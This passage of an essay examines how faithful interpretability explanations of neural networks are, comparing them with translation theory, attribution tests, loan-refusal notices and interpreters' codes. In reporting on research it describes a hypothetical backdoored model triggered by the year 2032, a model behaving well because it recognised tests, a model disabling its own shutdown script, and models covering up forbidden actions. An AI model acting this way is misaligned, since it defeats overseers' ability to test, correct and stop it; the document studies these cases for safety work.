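A curve like this suggests where to stop, but only for the behaviour plotted on its vertical axis. The full Pythia-1B does much more than count pairs, and its correlation with the pair frequencies is only 0.63. Small circuits can do far worse when the target is the model's own behaviour. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), GPT-2 circuits limited to 5% of the connections had faithfulness scores between −0.85 and 0.40, even on the kind of sentence used to find them.

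### How short a proof does the explanation allow?

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures both what an explanation captures and how simple it is by turning it into a mathematical proof that the network gets at least a certain share of inputs right. A good explanation should make the proof short and the guaranteed share close to the true accuracy.

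The team trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. One valid way to prove a model's accuracy is to test it on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average across the models, and requires no understanding of how the model works.

Shorter proofs have to use knowledge of how the networks work. Each network has one attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it and then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. One proof uses the network's structure to show that if the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on mixtures of those inputs. The shortest proofs use the whole account of how the attention head works.

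| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole account of the attention head | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than 5 percentage points. The third takes 16 times less computation than the second and loses another 25 percentage points.

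The guarantee falls because a proof must cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Mean ablation uses an average value, which may happen to be harmless, but a proof has to allow for the most damaging value. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, so more faithful explanations do get better guarantees.

It has also helped to choose between rival explanations. Two earlier papers had given conflicting accounts of how small networks learn to combine permutations (ways of reordering a set of objects). *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found structure that both had overlooked. The earlier accounts alone yielded no useful guarantee. For permutations of five objects, the new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the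 networks, and the calculation ran three times faster than trying every input. The program that calculates the guarantee doesn't assume the explanation is true, so a false explanation can lower the guaranteed accuracy but can't raise it above the network's true accuracy.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) did similar work on networks that do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Earlier researchers had described the algorithm but not how the MLP carried out its part. This paper explains how, with a formal proof.

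Nobody has yet extended the method to large language models. Small errors in different parts of a network often don't build up in practice, but a proof has to assume that they do unless researchers can explain why they don't. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix in the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. People also have to write these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main bottleneck for larger models.

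### Counting bits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which devised the example of the vault, funded the work on compact proofs but considers proofs about large networks unworkable in the long run. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a looser standard. An explanation may assume that there is no further structure until someone points some out, much as people estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. ARC then judges the explanation by a sum:

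$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise that remains}.$$

Both terms are in bits. An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$, so a coin landing heads is worth 1 bit.

ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that returns TRUE for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 heads in a row, or 256 bits. A partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR gate, which returns TRUE three times out of four on random inputs. Specifying OR rather than AND takes 1 bit, and the remaining surprise is $256\log_2(1/0.75)\approx 106$ bits, for a total of about 107.

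The full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit always gives the opposite answer to the top half, so one of them is always TRUE. Specifying how the two halves correspond, along with the final OR gate, takes 23 bits, and no surprise remains. A partial explanation that adds only the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits more to specify than the OR gate alone and reduces the surprise by barely more than 15 bits. By this measure, a detail is worth including if it reduces the surprise by more bits than it takes to specify.

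Which explanation is shorter depends on how much behaviour we want to explain. Suppose a table lists the state capital for each of 1,000 cities. Picking one of 50 capitals takes about 5.6 bits, so the table takes about 5,600. The two-step account assigns each city to a state, which also takes about 5,600 bits, and then assigns each state a capital, which takes about 280 more. If we only want to explain capitals, the table is shorter. But if the model also names the governor of each city's state, a second table takes another 5,600 bits, while the two-step account reuses its first step and needs only another 280.

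The bit counts also depend on conventions. The OR gate counts as 1 bit only if AND and OR were the only options and were equally likely.

Gauderis and colleagues also divide the description into an explanation and the corrections needed to recover the model's behaviour from it. The user first decides how much error is acceptable, then looks for the simplest explanation within that limit, rather than simply minimising the combined length of the two parts. This is possible because researchers know exactly what the network computes, whereas scientists usually have to work from noisy data.

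They also consider whether a reader can understand the explanation. A network may split into parts that are mathematically simpler but further from any human concept, and the split is an improvement only if the gain in simplicity outweighs the loss of familiarity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the extreme case of a zip file, which is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

Bit counting has so far been used to test explanations of very small networks. ARC uses surprise accounting to decide whether someone fully understands a network in *AlgZoo*, its collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters. ARC thinks that fully understanding networks with a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can fully understand language models.

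### When leaving things out helps

Many philosophers of science think that a simplified, or idealised, model can save the reader time and also explain something better than an exact one. A textbook explains the swing of a pendulum by gravity and the length of the string, and ignores air resistance. Including every such influence would improve the predictions but make it harder to see that length matters and the weight of the bob doesn't. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also use an idealised pendulum to connect understanding with compression, since one equation and a starting position can replace an endless list of positions.

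In the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, attention depends slightly on the order of the numbers, and the explanation ignores this. When Gross and colleagues set the order-dependent part to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. A fuller explanation would describe the networks more exactly, but it might suggest that order affects the answer, when in practice it hardly does.

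In a companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, list "explanatory virtues", properties that they believe make an explanation more likely to be true. They take the virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science. For choosing between explanations, they rate three most highly: simplicity, success in predicting new data, and being "hard to vary". An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

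$$\log P(\text{data}\mid E)-k(E),$$

where $k(E)$ is its complexity. With both terms in bits, this is the two-part total with its sign reversed, so a hard-to-vary explanation is one whose total no small edit can reduce. Noticing only the final OR gate fails this standard, because further observations bring the total down.

We can measure an explanation's simplicity by the number of things it mentions, the number of bits needed to write it down, or the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it, and these measures can disagree. Anthropic's largest transcoder used only 88 features on an average token, which is a small count, but specifying each one out of 10 million takes about 23 bits.

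Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuits well for accuracy. They rate them poorly for unification because researchers usually explain one task at a time and seldom ask which parts the tasks share. They find compact proofs promising because they account for many virtues at once. Jaburi also co-wrote the paper on permutations. Their framework can rule out an explanation that is both less accurate and more complicated than another, but it doesn't specify how much accuracy to give up for a given gain in simplicity.

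### The rare mechanism

A neural network, unlike a pendulum, might have a hidden part that changes its behaviour on a certain date. *Low probability estimation* describes an example from Hilton, a researcher on this problem, in which a deceptive model behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. An explanation that left out only this change could still do very well on all the measures above.

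Circuit tests would miss the omission unless the prompts included the trigger. A proof of average accuracy could also miss it, because a guarantee of 95.3% on 16.8 million inputs allows about 790,000 errors without specifying where they are. Counting the bits needed to state an explanation and its exceptions can even favour the omission. If the trigger appears once in a million test cases, listing that case as an exception takes about 20 bits, plus a few for what the model did, while describing the mechanism behind it would probably take many more.

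Researchers can adjust the measures to give rare cases more weight. Gauderis and colleagues let the user choose the inputs on which to measure error. An auditor could therefore concentrate on dangerous inputs, but would need some idea of what they look like. Researchers can also search for the worst omission instead of sampling at random, which is how Wang and colleagues found the gap in their circuit. But they searched over sets of parts to remove, and finding a hidden trigger may require searching over inputs too.

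Hilton hopes to estimate the probability of rare behaviour from the model's internals, since even a very large number of ordinary tests might never trigger it. In experiments on transformers with one to four layers, his team's method for doing this did better than random testing, but the best methods that used only inputs and outputs did better still. So for now, an idealised explanation can be excellent for understanding what a model normally does but give no assurance about what it might do in rare cases.

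### Omission and concealment

Translators leave things out too. An abridged English edition of *Les Misérables* might drop Victor Hugo's long account of the Battle of Waterloo. Readers curious about Waterloo will know to look for a fuller edition if the title page says "abridged", but otherwise they may conclude that Hugo never wrote about it. An unlabeled edition misleads them because they take it to be the whole book, even if it omits no more than a labeled one.

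None of the papers on neural networks makes this comparison, but it applies to short explanations of those networks. "First Texas, then Austin" is a fair summary if it comes with a note that there is also a shortcut. Some methods include such notes, such as the error terms in attribution graphs. Wu and colleagues go further in their proofs by constructing an idealised version of the network and calculating a limit on how far the real one can depart from it.

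The comparison with an abridged novel is imperfect because the abridger has read the whole book and can list the missing chapters, while researchers often know only how much they have left out. That amount is a poor guide to importance. The subsets that Chang and Bergen found can make up less than 0.2% of a model's weights, yet removing them drastically worsens its predictions. A useful note would therefore distinguish parts that researchers tested and found unimportant from parts that nobody has examined.

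Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance, and they also published their worst incompleteness score. A summary that gave only the 87% figure would be accurate, but its readers would probably think the circuit was nearly the whole mechanism.

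## Does the purpose of an explanation decide what counts as faithful?

Someone who wants a rough idea of how GPT-2 small handles names may need only the 87% figure. A developer who plans to remove that ability also needs to know what the circuit misses. Similarly, one school of translation theory holds that a translation's purpose determines how closely it should follow the original.

### Skopos theory

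The German linguist Hans Vermeer proposed this view in 1978 and named it after *skopos*, the Greek word for purpose. He thought linguistics alone could not settle the old debate over free and faithful translation, because translating is an action with a purpose, and comparing two languages doesn't show what people want the new text for.

On this account, a translator starts from a commission. The client explains what the translation is for and who will read it and where, and the two agree on practical matters such as the deadline and the fee. If the client doesn't know enough about the other culture to specify all this, the translator helps work it out.

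Suppose the University of New South Wales wants an Indonesian version of a web page that describes it as highly ranked and renowned for its graduates. If the readers are prospective students and their parents, the translator can explain unfamiliar terms and adopt the tone that Indonesian universities use. That version would be useless to a consumer regulator checking the page for misleading claims. The regulator needs every boast left exactly as vague as it is in English, even though such a translation would probably put students off.

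Katharina Reiss and Vermeer developed the theory in a 1984 book, *Grundlegung einer allgemeinen Translationstheorie*. Its first rule, the skopos rule, requires the translator to produce a text that works for its users in the way they want. The coherence rule ranks second and requires the translation to make sense to its readers in their own situation. The fidelity rule ranks last and requires some relationship between the translation and the original, but how close depends on the purpose and on how the translator understands the original.

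Dynamic equivalence ties a translation to the effect of the original, whereas skopos theory allows a translation to serve a purpose the original didn't have. Reiss and Vermeer also held that translation is not clearly reversible, so a good translation may fail a back-translation test. The students' page could be a good translation even if translating it back into English produced several explanations that weren't in the original.

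### Can a purpose excuse anything?

People sometimes sum up the skopos rule as "the end justifies the means", which is what worries its critics. Suppose the university commissions a translation of an inspection report to attract students, and the translator drops the findings about overcrowded classes. The result seems to satisfy all three rules, because it serves the client's purpose, reads well, and still has some relationship to the original.

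The translation scholar Christiane Nord accepts that purpose should guide a translation but adds a second principle, loyalty. In *Translating as a Purposeful Activity* (1997), she distinguishes fidelity, which is a relationship between two texts, from loyalty, which is a responsibility to people, including the original author, the client and the readers. A loyal translator doesn't pursue a purpose that conflicts with what the author was trying to do, or mislead readers about what they are getting. The doctored inspection report does both. If readers expect a translation to follow the original closely and this one doesn't, the translator should tell them.

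Nord also distinguishes documentary from instrumental translation. A documentary translation reports on a text written for other readers, and its own readers know this. Nabokov's *Onegin*, with its extensive footnotes, is an extreme case. An instrumental translation serves its own purpose in the new culture. For example, someone can follow a translated washing machine manual without caring what the Korean original was like.

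### Who is owed loyalty when the source is a network?

Nord's principle doesn't transfer neatly to neural networks, because a network's computation has no author whose intentions an explanation could betray.

The remaining loyalty is to the people who commission an explanation, those who read it, and those affected by the resulting decisions. An author can complain about a bad translation, but a network can't complain about a bad explanation, so researchers have to find the errors by experimenting on the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, which would give such experiments something to find.

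The distinction between documentary and instrumental translation carries over more easily. For example, a schoolchild could use a table of the state capitals Claude names for each city as an atlas, and correcting Claude's mistakes would improve it for that use. An auditor who wants to know what Claude answers needs the mistakes left in. Only the auditor is using the table as an explanation of Claude. Calling an explanation faithful implies that it is documentary, so the standard of faithfulness stays the same even when a purpose calls for an instrumental text. That text is a different product, and loyalty to readers requires labeling it as one.

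### Three choices in a faithfulness test

Even documentary explanations serve different purposes, and researchers test them in conflicting ways. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) consider what could justify choosing one test over another. They study explanations that point to the parts of an input that mattered, such as words in a review or entries in a loan application. They call these parts "features", but "input features" is clearer here because "features" can also mean patterns in a network's activations.

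Shanklin and colleagues write a test of an explanation $e$ as

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big].$$

Each $\omega$ compares the model's score on the original input with its score on an altered one. The test's designer chooses which comparisons to make ($\nu$), how to assess each result ($\ell$), and how to combine the assessments into one number ($\mathcal{A}$), for instance by averaging them. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing tests in this form, and each ranks explanations as it did before.

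Two of the eight are sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which DeYoung and others introduced in 2020. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for its answer on the full input, and let $R$ be the set of input features that an explanation names. Then

$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(\text{only }R),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(\text{all but }R).$$

An explanation does well if it has low sufficiency, meaning the named features are nearly enough to produce the score, and high comprehensiveness, meaning the score drops sharply without them.

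Shanklin and colleagues construct an example with four input features and a score of 20 on the full input. One explanation names features 2 and 3, and another names features 3 and 4:

| Features named | Score with only these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without these | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 13 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 14 | 1 | 19 |

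Both tests measure correctly, but the explanation that names 2 and 3 is more faithful by sufficiency, and the one that names 3 and 4 is more faithful by comprehensiveness.

A third test, infidelity, applies to explanations that give every feature a number, and measures how well those numbers predict changes in the score. In the example, removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so an explanation that gives exactly these numbers is perfect by this test. But its two highest-ranked features, 1 and 2, do worse than either pair in the table on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The best explanation is therefore different for each of the three tests.

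Shanklin and colleagues think tests of faithfulness disagree mainly because the general requirement their designers share is incomplete. It says that what an explanation claims about the model must be correct, but it doesn't specify the claim. "Features 2 and 3 mattered" could mean that the model needs them or that they are enough. Shanklin and colleagues consider this a bigger source of disagreement than differences in what designers mean by "faithful" or in how accurately the tests measure it. They argue that an explanation's use has to determine which claim it makes, and they point to a similar idea in a 2021 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, who proposed holding an explanation to the causal story that people read into it. This is close to Nord's point about readers' expectations, though Shanklin and colleagues don't discuss translation.

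They also limit their account to tests that change the input and leave the model unchanged, so applying it to circuits and features inside a network is an inference. Much of it seems to fit, though. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by keeping only its heads, which resembles sufficiency. The later work on AND and OR gates tested circuits by removing them, which resembles comprehensiveness. Miller and colleagues got different scores for one circuit by changing the replacement values and the order of averaging, which correspond to the account's comparisons and its way of combining them.

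The idea that purpose decides what counts as faithful fits the choice between behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness less well. Shanklin and colleagues give a very similar choice as an example of a deeper disagreement over which facts about a model an explanation has to match at all. A bank or an auditor can decide which kind of faithfulness it needs, but that decision doesn't make evidence of one kind count as evidence of the other.

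### Explaining a refused loan

Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices that American lenders must send to people they turn down, to see how far a real setting narrows the choices. Since the 1970s the law has required lenders to give the "principal reasons" for a refusal. According to the official interpretation, these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Congress wanted to make lenders less likely to discriminate by requiring them to explain themselves. The notices are also meant to help applicants improve their finances or spot errors in their records.

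Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select the reasons when a machine learning model makes the decision. They start with a reference profile that the model would approve and change its factors to the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order. Each factor's average effect on the score is its Shapley value, a standard measure of how much each contributor adds to a joint result. The notice then lists the factors with the largest values.

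The purpose of the notice helps determine which reference profile to use. The bank's researchers allowed several, but their example used a strong one, at the 75th percentile on every measure. Shanklin and colleagues argue for using an applicant who barely qualifies, because the notice should show where the application fell short of approval. Suppose a rejected applicant has four years of credit history and has used 90% of their credit limit. If they are compared with a strong applicant who has 25 years of history and 30% use, the short history may look like the main problem. The main problem is clearly the borrowing, which the applicant can do something about, when the comparison is with someone who barely qualified with five years and 40%.

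An explanation's purpose is less helpful when factors interact. In another of Shanklin and colleagues' examples, a short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk score if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
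| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries but not credit use. If the lender's record of credit use was wrong, correcting it would have helped the applicant most, but the notice would give them no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the last column isn't a general solution. Suppose the penalty applies if *either* of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one changes nothing, so this method would give both a value of zero and the notice would mention neither. Circuit research has the same problem with AND and OR gates, but here it affects whether someone understands why they were denied a mortgage. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the aim of helping applicants counts against the Shapley ranking but doesn't supply a rule to replace it. The regulations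 don't supply one either, since they don't require lenders to explain how a factor affected the decision.

The case also shows why it matters whose purpose counts. In skopos theory the client commissions the text, and here the client is the lender, who might prefer reasons that nobody will dispute. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier work warning that loosely defined explanations let companies choose ones that are hard to contest. The law limits this, much as Nord's principle of loyalty would, by requiring the lender to report factors the model really used, whatever the lender wants the notice to achieve.

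### Full understanding or useful results?

Interpretability researchers have also been arguing about purpose, mostly about what to work on. Many had hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned away from that goal. They now start with a practical aim, such as finding evidence that a model is scheming against its developers, then choose a "proxy task" on current models to check whether they are making real progress towards it.

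Their main example comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The team did this without anything close to a complete account of the model.

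The best argument for the pragmatic approach comes from sparse autoencoders. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations from a given number of features. The scores improved, but the team could not tell how much an improvement mattered, because perfect reconstruction was unrealistic and nobody knew how much error was too much. They learned far more from concrete tasks. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

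Nanda and colleagues also recommend trying the simplest method first. They had found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through mathematics problems, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, and the team could investigate it without examining the model's activations. They read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

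One commenter on the post objected that the most important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for using them, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and want some of the field to continue it. But they think the field already does too much of it because researchers enjoy it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post by yogesh, argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. This is a fair warning about badly chosen tasks, but a task can itself test understanding, as when researchers try to discover a goal that colleagues have secretly trained into a model.

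The fullest reply is *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal essay by a researcher at OpenAI. It compares pragmatic methods to fixing a program by printing a few values, each of which gives a small and possibly misleading clue. Full understanding is more like using a debugger, which shows the inside of the running program and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. It would matter most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or only pretending to be. It might also stay useful for longer, because future systems may differ greatly from today's, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

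The essay also argues that progress towards full understanding can be measured. The circuit for indirect objects had 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels. The OpenAI team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and its circuits passed a somewhat stricter ablation test. But the team trained new models to have simple circuits, so the result doesn't show that existing models can be explained this way. The essay acknowledges this, and also acknowledges that every current method scores zero on the strictest existing tests.

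A commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. The commenter added that if ambitious researchers settle for more reliable answers instead of certain ones, it is unclear how their programme differs from the pragmatic one.

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata revived hopes for full understanding by revisiting InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had seemed almost unreadable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment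 Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. Potts does not oppose ambitious research, though. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he points out that people built these networks, which should make them easier to understand than living things, and that biologists are not discouraged from studying those.

Anthropic's team has made a similar shift, though it still does some basic science. According to Lindsey, the team now investigates incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. This practical purpose makes the standard of faithfulness stricter, because an account that only reproduced the model's actions would leave out what the investigators want to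 know.

Usefulness can't replace faithfulness even in the pragmatists' favourite example. The 8% figure is a better estimate of how Claude would behave outside a test only if the subtracted direction represents awareness of being tested. If subtracting it just made Claude less restrained, the figure would measure the effect of reduced restraint instead. The auditors' purpose therefore depends on a claim about the model's internals that someone has to check.

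### What a purpose can settle

The purpose of an explanation can legitimately decide most of how to test it. A developer who wants to delete an ability should remove the proposed circuit and see whether the ability disappears, which tests comprehensiveness. Someone who wants a smaller model that does the same task should keep only the circuit and see whether it still does the task, which tests sufficiency. The purpose also determines which inputs to try and what should replace the missing parts.

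How to combine the results also depends on the purpose. A teacher showing students how a model usually works can rely on an average, while an auditor looking for a hidden trigger should care about the worst result. Wiblin, introducing a July 2025 interview with Nanda, suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people get by, provided that other techniques cover what it misses. Whether that is good enough depends on what is missed and whether the other techniques would catch it.

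Once someone has fixed the claim, the inputs and the method, the result depends on the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise argue that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined, though they base this on their view that networks contain implicit explanations. If the name mover heads in GPT-2 small copy names, an explanation in which they count commas is false no matter who uses it. A false explanation can still be useful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlights were, but serving a purpose doesn't make it faithful.

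Purpose also can't settle a conflict between purposes, as the interacting factors in the loan example show, or justify choosing a test after seeing the scores. A lender that tried several reference profiles and kept the one that gave the least embarrassing reasons could say that any of them suited some purpose. Shanklin and colleagues recommend publishing the choices behind a test and the reasons for them. An applicant or a regulator could then challenge the reference profile, although publication would work better if the lender also had to commit to a profile before running the model.

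## What would the professional rules of interpreters require of an explanation?

An interpreter translates speech, often for people who can't check the result. A judge who knows no Spanish, for example, has to rely on the interpreter's English version of a Spanish speaker's testimony. Overseers, the people or bodies that must judge or control an AI system, depend on explanations of its activations in much the same way. The interpreting profession has written rules for this situation, which apply to explanations of neural networks only by analogy.

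### What the codes have in common

The U.S. Courts' *Standards for Performance and Professional Responsibility for Contract Court Interpreters* require interpreters in federal courts to keep the original level of language and to alter, omit or add nothing. Interpreters must correct any error they discover during the proceeding and tell the judge at once if they doubt their ability to do the job. They must also disclose any real or perceived conflict of interest, and may not work on a case in which they have one.

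The Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators has very similar rules, and its *Code of Ethics and Code of Conduct* (2012) adds detail about awkward speech. In court, interpreters keep hesitations and incoherent statements, and they render obvious lies as accurately as anything else. If something is unclear, they ask the speaker to repeat or explain it and tell everyone present that they are doing so. Interpreters may testify that their rendering was accurate, but not that the listeners understood it.

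The US association of judiciary interpreters and translators, NAJIT, requires its members to tell the court and all parties about a conflict of interest as soon as they notice it, according to the canon quoted in its *Some Thoughts on Impartiality and Neutrality*. *Time for a Paradigm Shift, Part III* (Korp Edwards, 2012), a post on NAJIT's blog, sums up accuracy as matching every unit of meaning in what the interpreter hears. ISO's international standard for legal work, *Interpreting services* (2019), defines interpreting as conveying meaning and register (level of formality). It leaves conduct to the professional codes and states that no universally agreed rules exist.

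Medical interpreters have more discretion than court interpreters. The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care, a US body, is revising its 2004 code. The draft standards in its *Prompts and Examples* still forbid adding, omitting or distorting ideas, but an interpreter who makes a mistake first considers how much it matters and when to correct it. A patient who misunderstands a dose may come to harm, so the interpreter also watches for signs of confusion and may step in. In court, simplifying a question changes the evidence, and under guidance from Delaware Courts it is not the interpreter's task to make sure the defendant understands the trial.

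### Why courts do not want word-for-word renderings

Lawyers and judges often ask interpreters to be "verbatim", but Estrada (2026) explains in *On Verbatim* that this is the standard for court reporters, who stay within one language. In a capital murder trial, a witness said in Spanish that the victim "estaba agonizando", and the interpreter rendered it as "she was agonizing". After consulting a second interpreter, the interpreter corrected the record to "she was dying", which is all the Spanish means. The literal version had suggested a tortured death, which could have made the crime seem worse.

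A natural rendering can also add meaning. In Estrada's example, defendants are asked whether they have had an opportunity to read a report. If the interpreter asks whether they have had *time* to read it, as people casually do in Spanish, they start complaining that they were rushed.

The code of the New Jersey Courts calls for the "closest natural equivalent" of the message, a phrase Nida also used. But no court would let an interpreter change a kiss to a handshake because the jury would find a handshake more familiar. The model code for state courts that the Delaware Courts publish rules out literal renderings that distort the meaning, yet requires interpreters to keep a speaker's apparent misstatements. The interpreter may change the wording and grammar but must keep the content and the speaker's manner.

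This is a useful standard for explanations too. It would allow "Texas" in place of a list of numbers, since nobody can read the list, but it would not allow the account to be tidier or more confident than the computation. A phrase like "the model decides" can add a claim just as easily as "time" did.

### Nobody is a neutral conduit

Lambert argues in *How ethical are codes of ethics* that translators' choices always reflect their own view of the world and have a moral side. The codes can give the opposite impression, that a good interpreter has no influence on the message. Viezzi, in *Rules of Professional Conduct*, calls rules about accuracy "inherently fuzzy" and rules about impartiality potentially controversial.

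Courtroom studies support the objection. In an experiment by the linguist Susan Berk-Seligson, mock jurors heard one of two English versions of the same Spanish testimony. They found the witness more competent and trustworthy when the interpreter kept polite words such as "sir". In recordings of Australian hearings, Sandra Hale found that interpreters often dropped words like "well" and "now" from lawyers' questions, although lawyers use them to challenge a witness. Hale is now in the group that has been reviewing the Australian code since August 2025, according to NAATI's *AUSIT Code of Ethics and Code of Conduct Review*.

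These findings count against the idea that an interpreter is a neutral conduit, but they also give good reason for the rule about register, because the interpreters changed the impression a speaker made without changing any fact. The duties to correct mistakes and admit doubts also make sense only for someone who can be wrong.

The medical interpreting profession has responded by relying less on fixed rules. NCIHC's *Introduction to the Revised Code* encourages interpreters to choose the action that best serves the profession's values in the situation. That suits a trained person who is in the room and can answer for the choice. It would be risky for software that explains activations, because a reader can't tell where the software departed from the original or why.

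The software isn't neutral either. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) gets much of its style from the summaries used in its warm start. Researchers who label features by hand also choose their words. "Deception" and "text about lying" might both fit the examples that activate a feature, but an auditor would react to them very differently.

### How often interpreters fall short

The best-known figures on interpreting errors come from a 2003 study by Glenn Flores and colleagues of recorded medical appointments for Spanish-speaking children in the United States. They counted 396 errors, about 31 per visit, and judged that 63% could have affected the child's care. One mother was told to put an oral antibiotic into her child's ears. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, the patient's 11-year-old sibling interpreted at one visit and made 58 errors, 84% of which had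 potential clinical consequences. Hospital interpreters did better, but about half of their errors also had potential clinical consequences.

Flores and colleagues (2012) recorded visits to the two largest paediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts for a larger study, *Errors of medical interpretation*. According to KFF Health News' *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps*, they found 1,884 errors in 57 visits, and 18% of the errors were potentially consequential. The share of errors that were potentially consequential was 12% with professional interpreters, 22% with untrained ones such as relatives, and 20% with no interpreter. Among professionals with at least 100 hours of training, it was 2%.

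These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't show how many dangerous errors each group made. They also depend on who judges the danger and who is interpreting. But the advantage of professionals is consistent, and *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* (2023), a review, found it in five US studies.

The most common errors are not always the most serious. Omissions were the most frequent errors in the recorded conversations covered by the review. In *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters* (2019), raters considered about half of all errors by untrained interpreters important, and most of the important ones were mistranslations. A useful evaluation therefore has to record both the type of each error and how serious it is.

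### Scoring an explanation by its errors

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a framework for evaluating translations that does this. A reviewer marks each error and assigns it a category. Four of the categories for accuracy are:

- omission, where something in the original is missing;
- addition, where the translation contains something the original doesn't;
- mistranslation, where the translation misstates something in the original;
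- untranslated text, where words remain in the original language.

The reviewer also rates how severe each error is. A common scheme gives 1 penalty point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, which could cause harm or make the translation unfit for use. Organisations can set other weights.

Suppose someone sends a model a photograph of a wild mushroom and asks whether it is safe to eat. Suppose also that careful experiments have established what one activation represents: the mushroom is probably a chanterelle, it could be a poisonous lookalike, the user wants to cook it tonight, and the question is about food. An explainer, the tool that writes the explanation, produces this:

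> The model has identified the mushroom as a chanterelle. The user wants to cook it tonight in butter. Feature 20,417 is active.

Feature 20,417 responds to questions about food. An auditor who wants to know whether the model recognised the danger might score the explanation as follows:

| Error | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of the poisonous lookalike | omission | critical | 25 |
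| "Has identified" instead of "probably" | mistranslation | major | 5 |
| "In butter" | addition | minor | 1 |
| "Feature 20,417" without a description | untranslated text | minor | 1 |
| Total | | | 32 |

A reconstruction score might miss nearly all of this. Dingeto found that one NLA's reconstructor relied mostly on the general subject of a description. This explanation gets the subject right, so it could score well while hiding the one fact the auditor needs.

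The table also shows that checking the explanation sentence by sentence, however carefully, can find errors worth at most 7 of the 32 points. The other 25 are for a missing sentence, which a reader can find only by comparing the explanation with the activation. The total doesn't show that one omission accounts for most of the score, since 32 trivial additions would also total 32.

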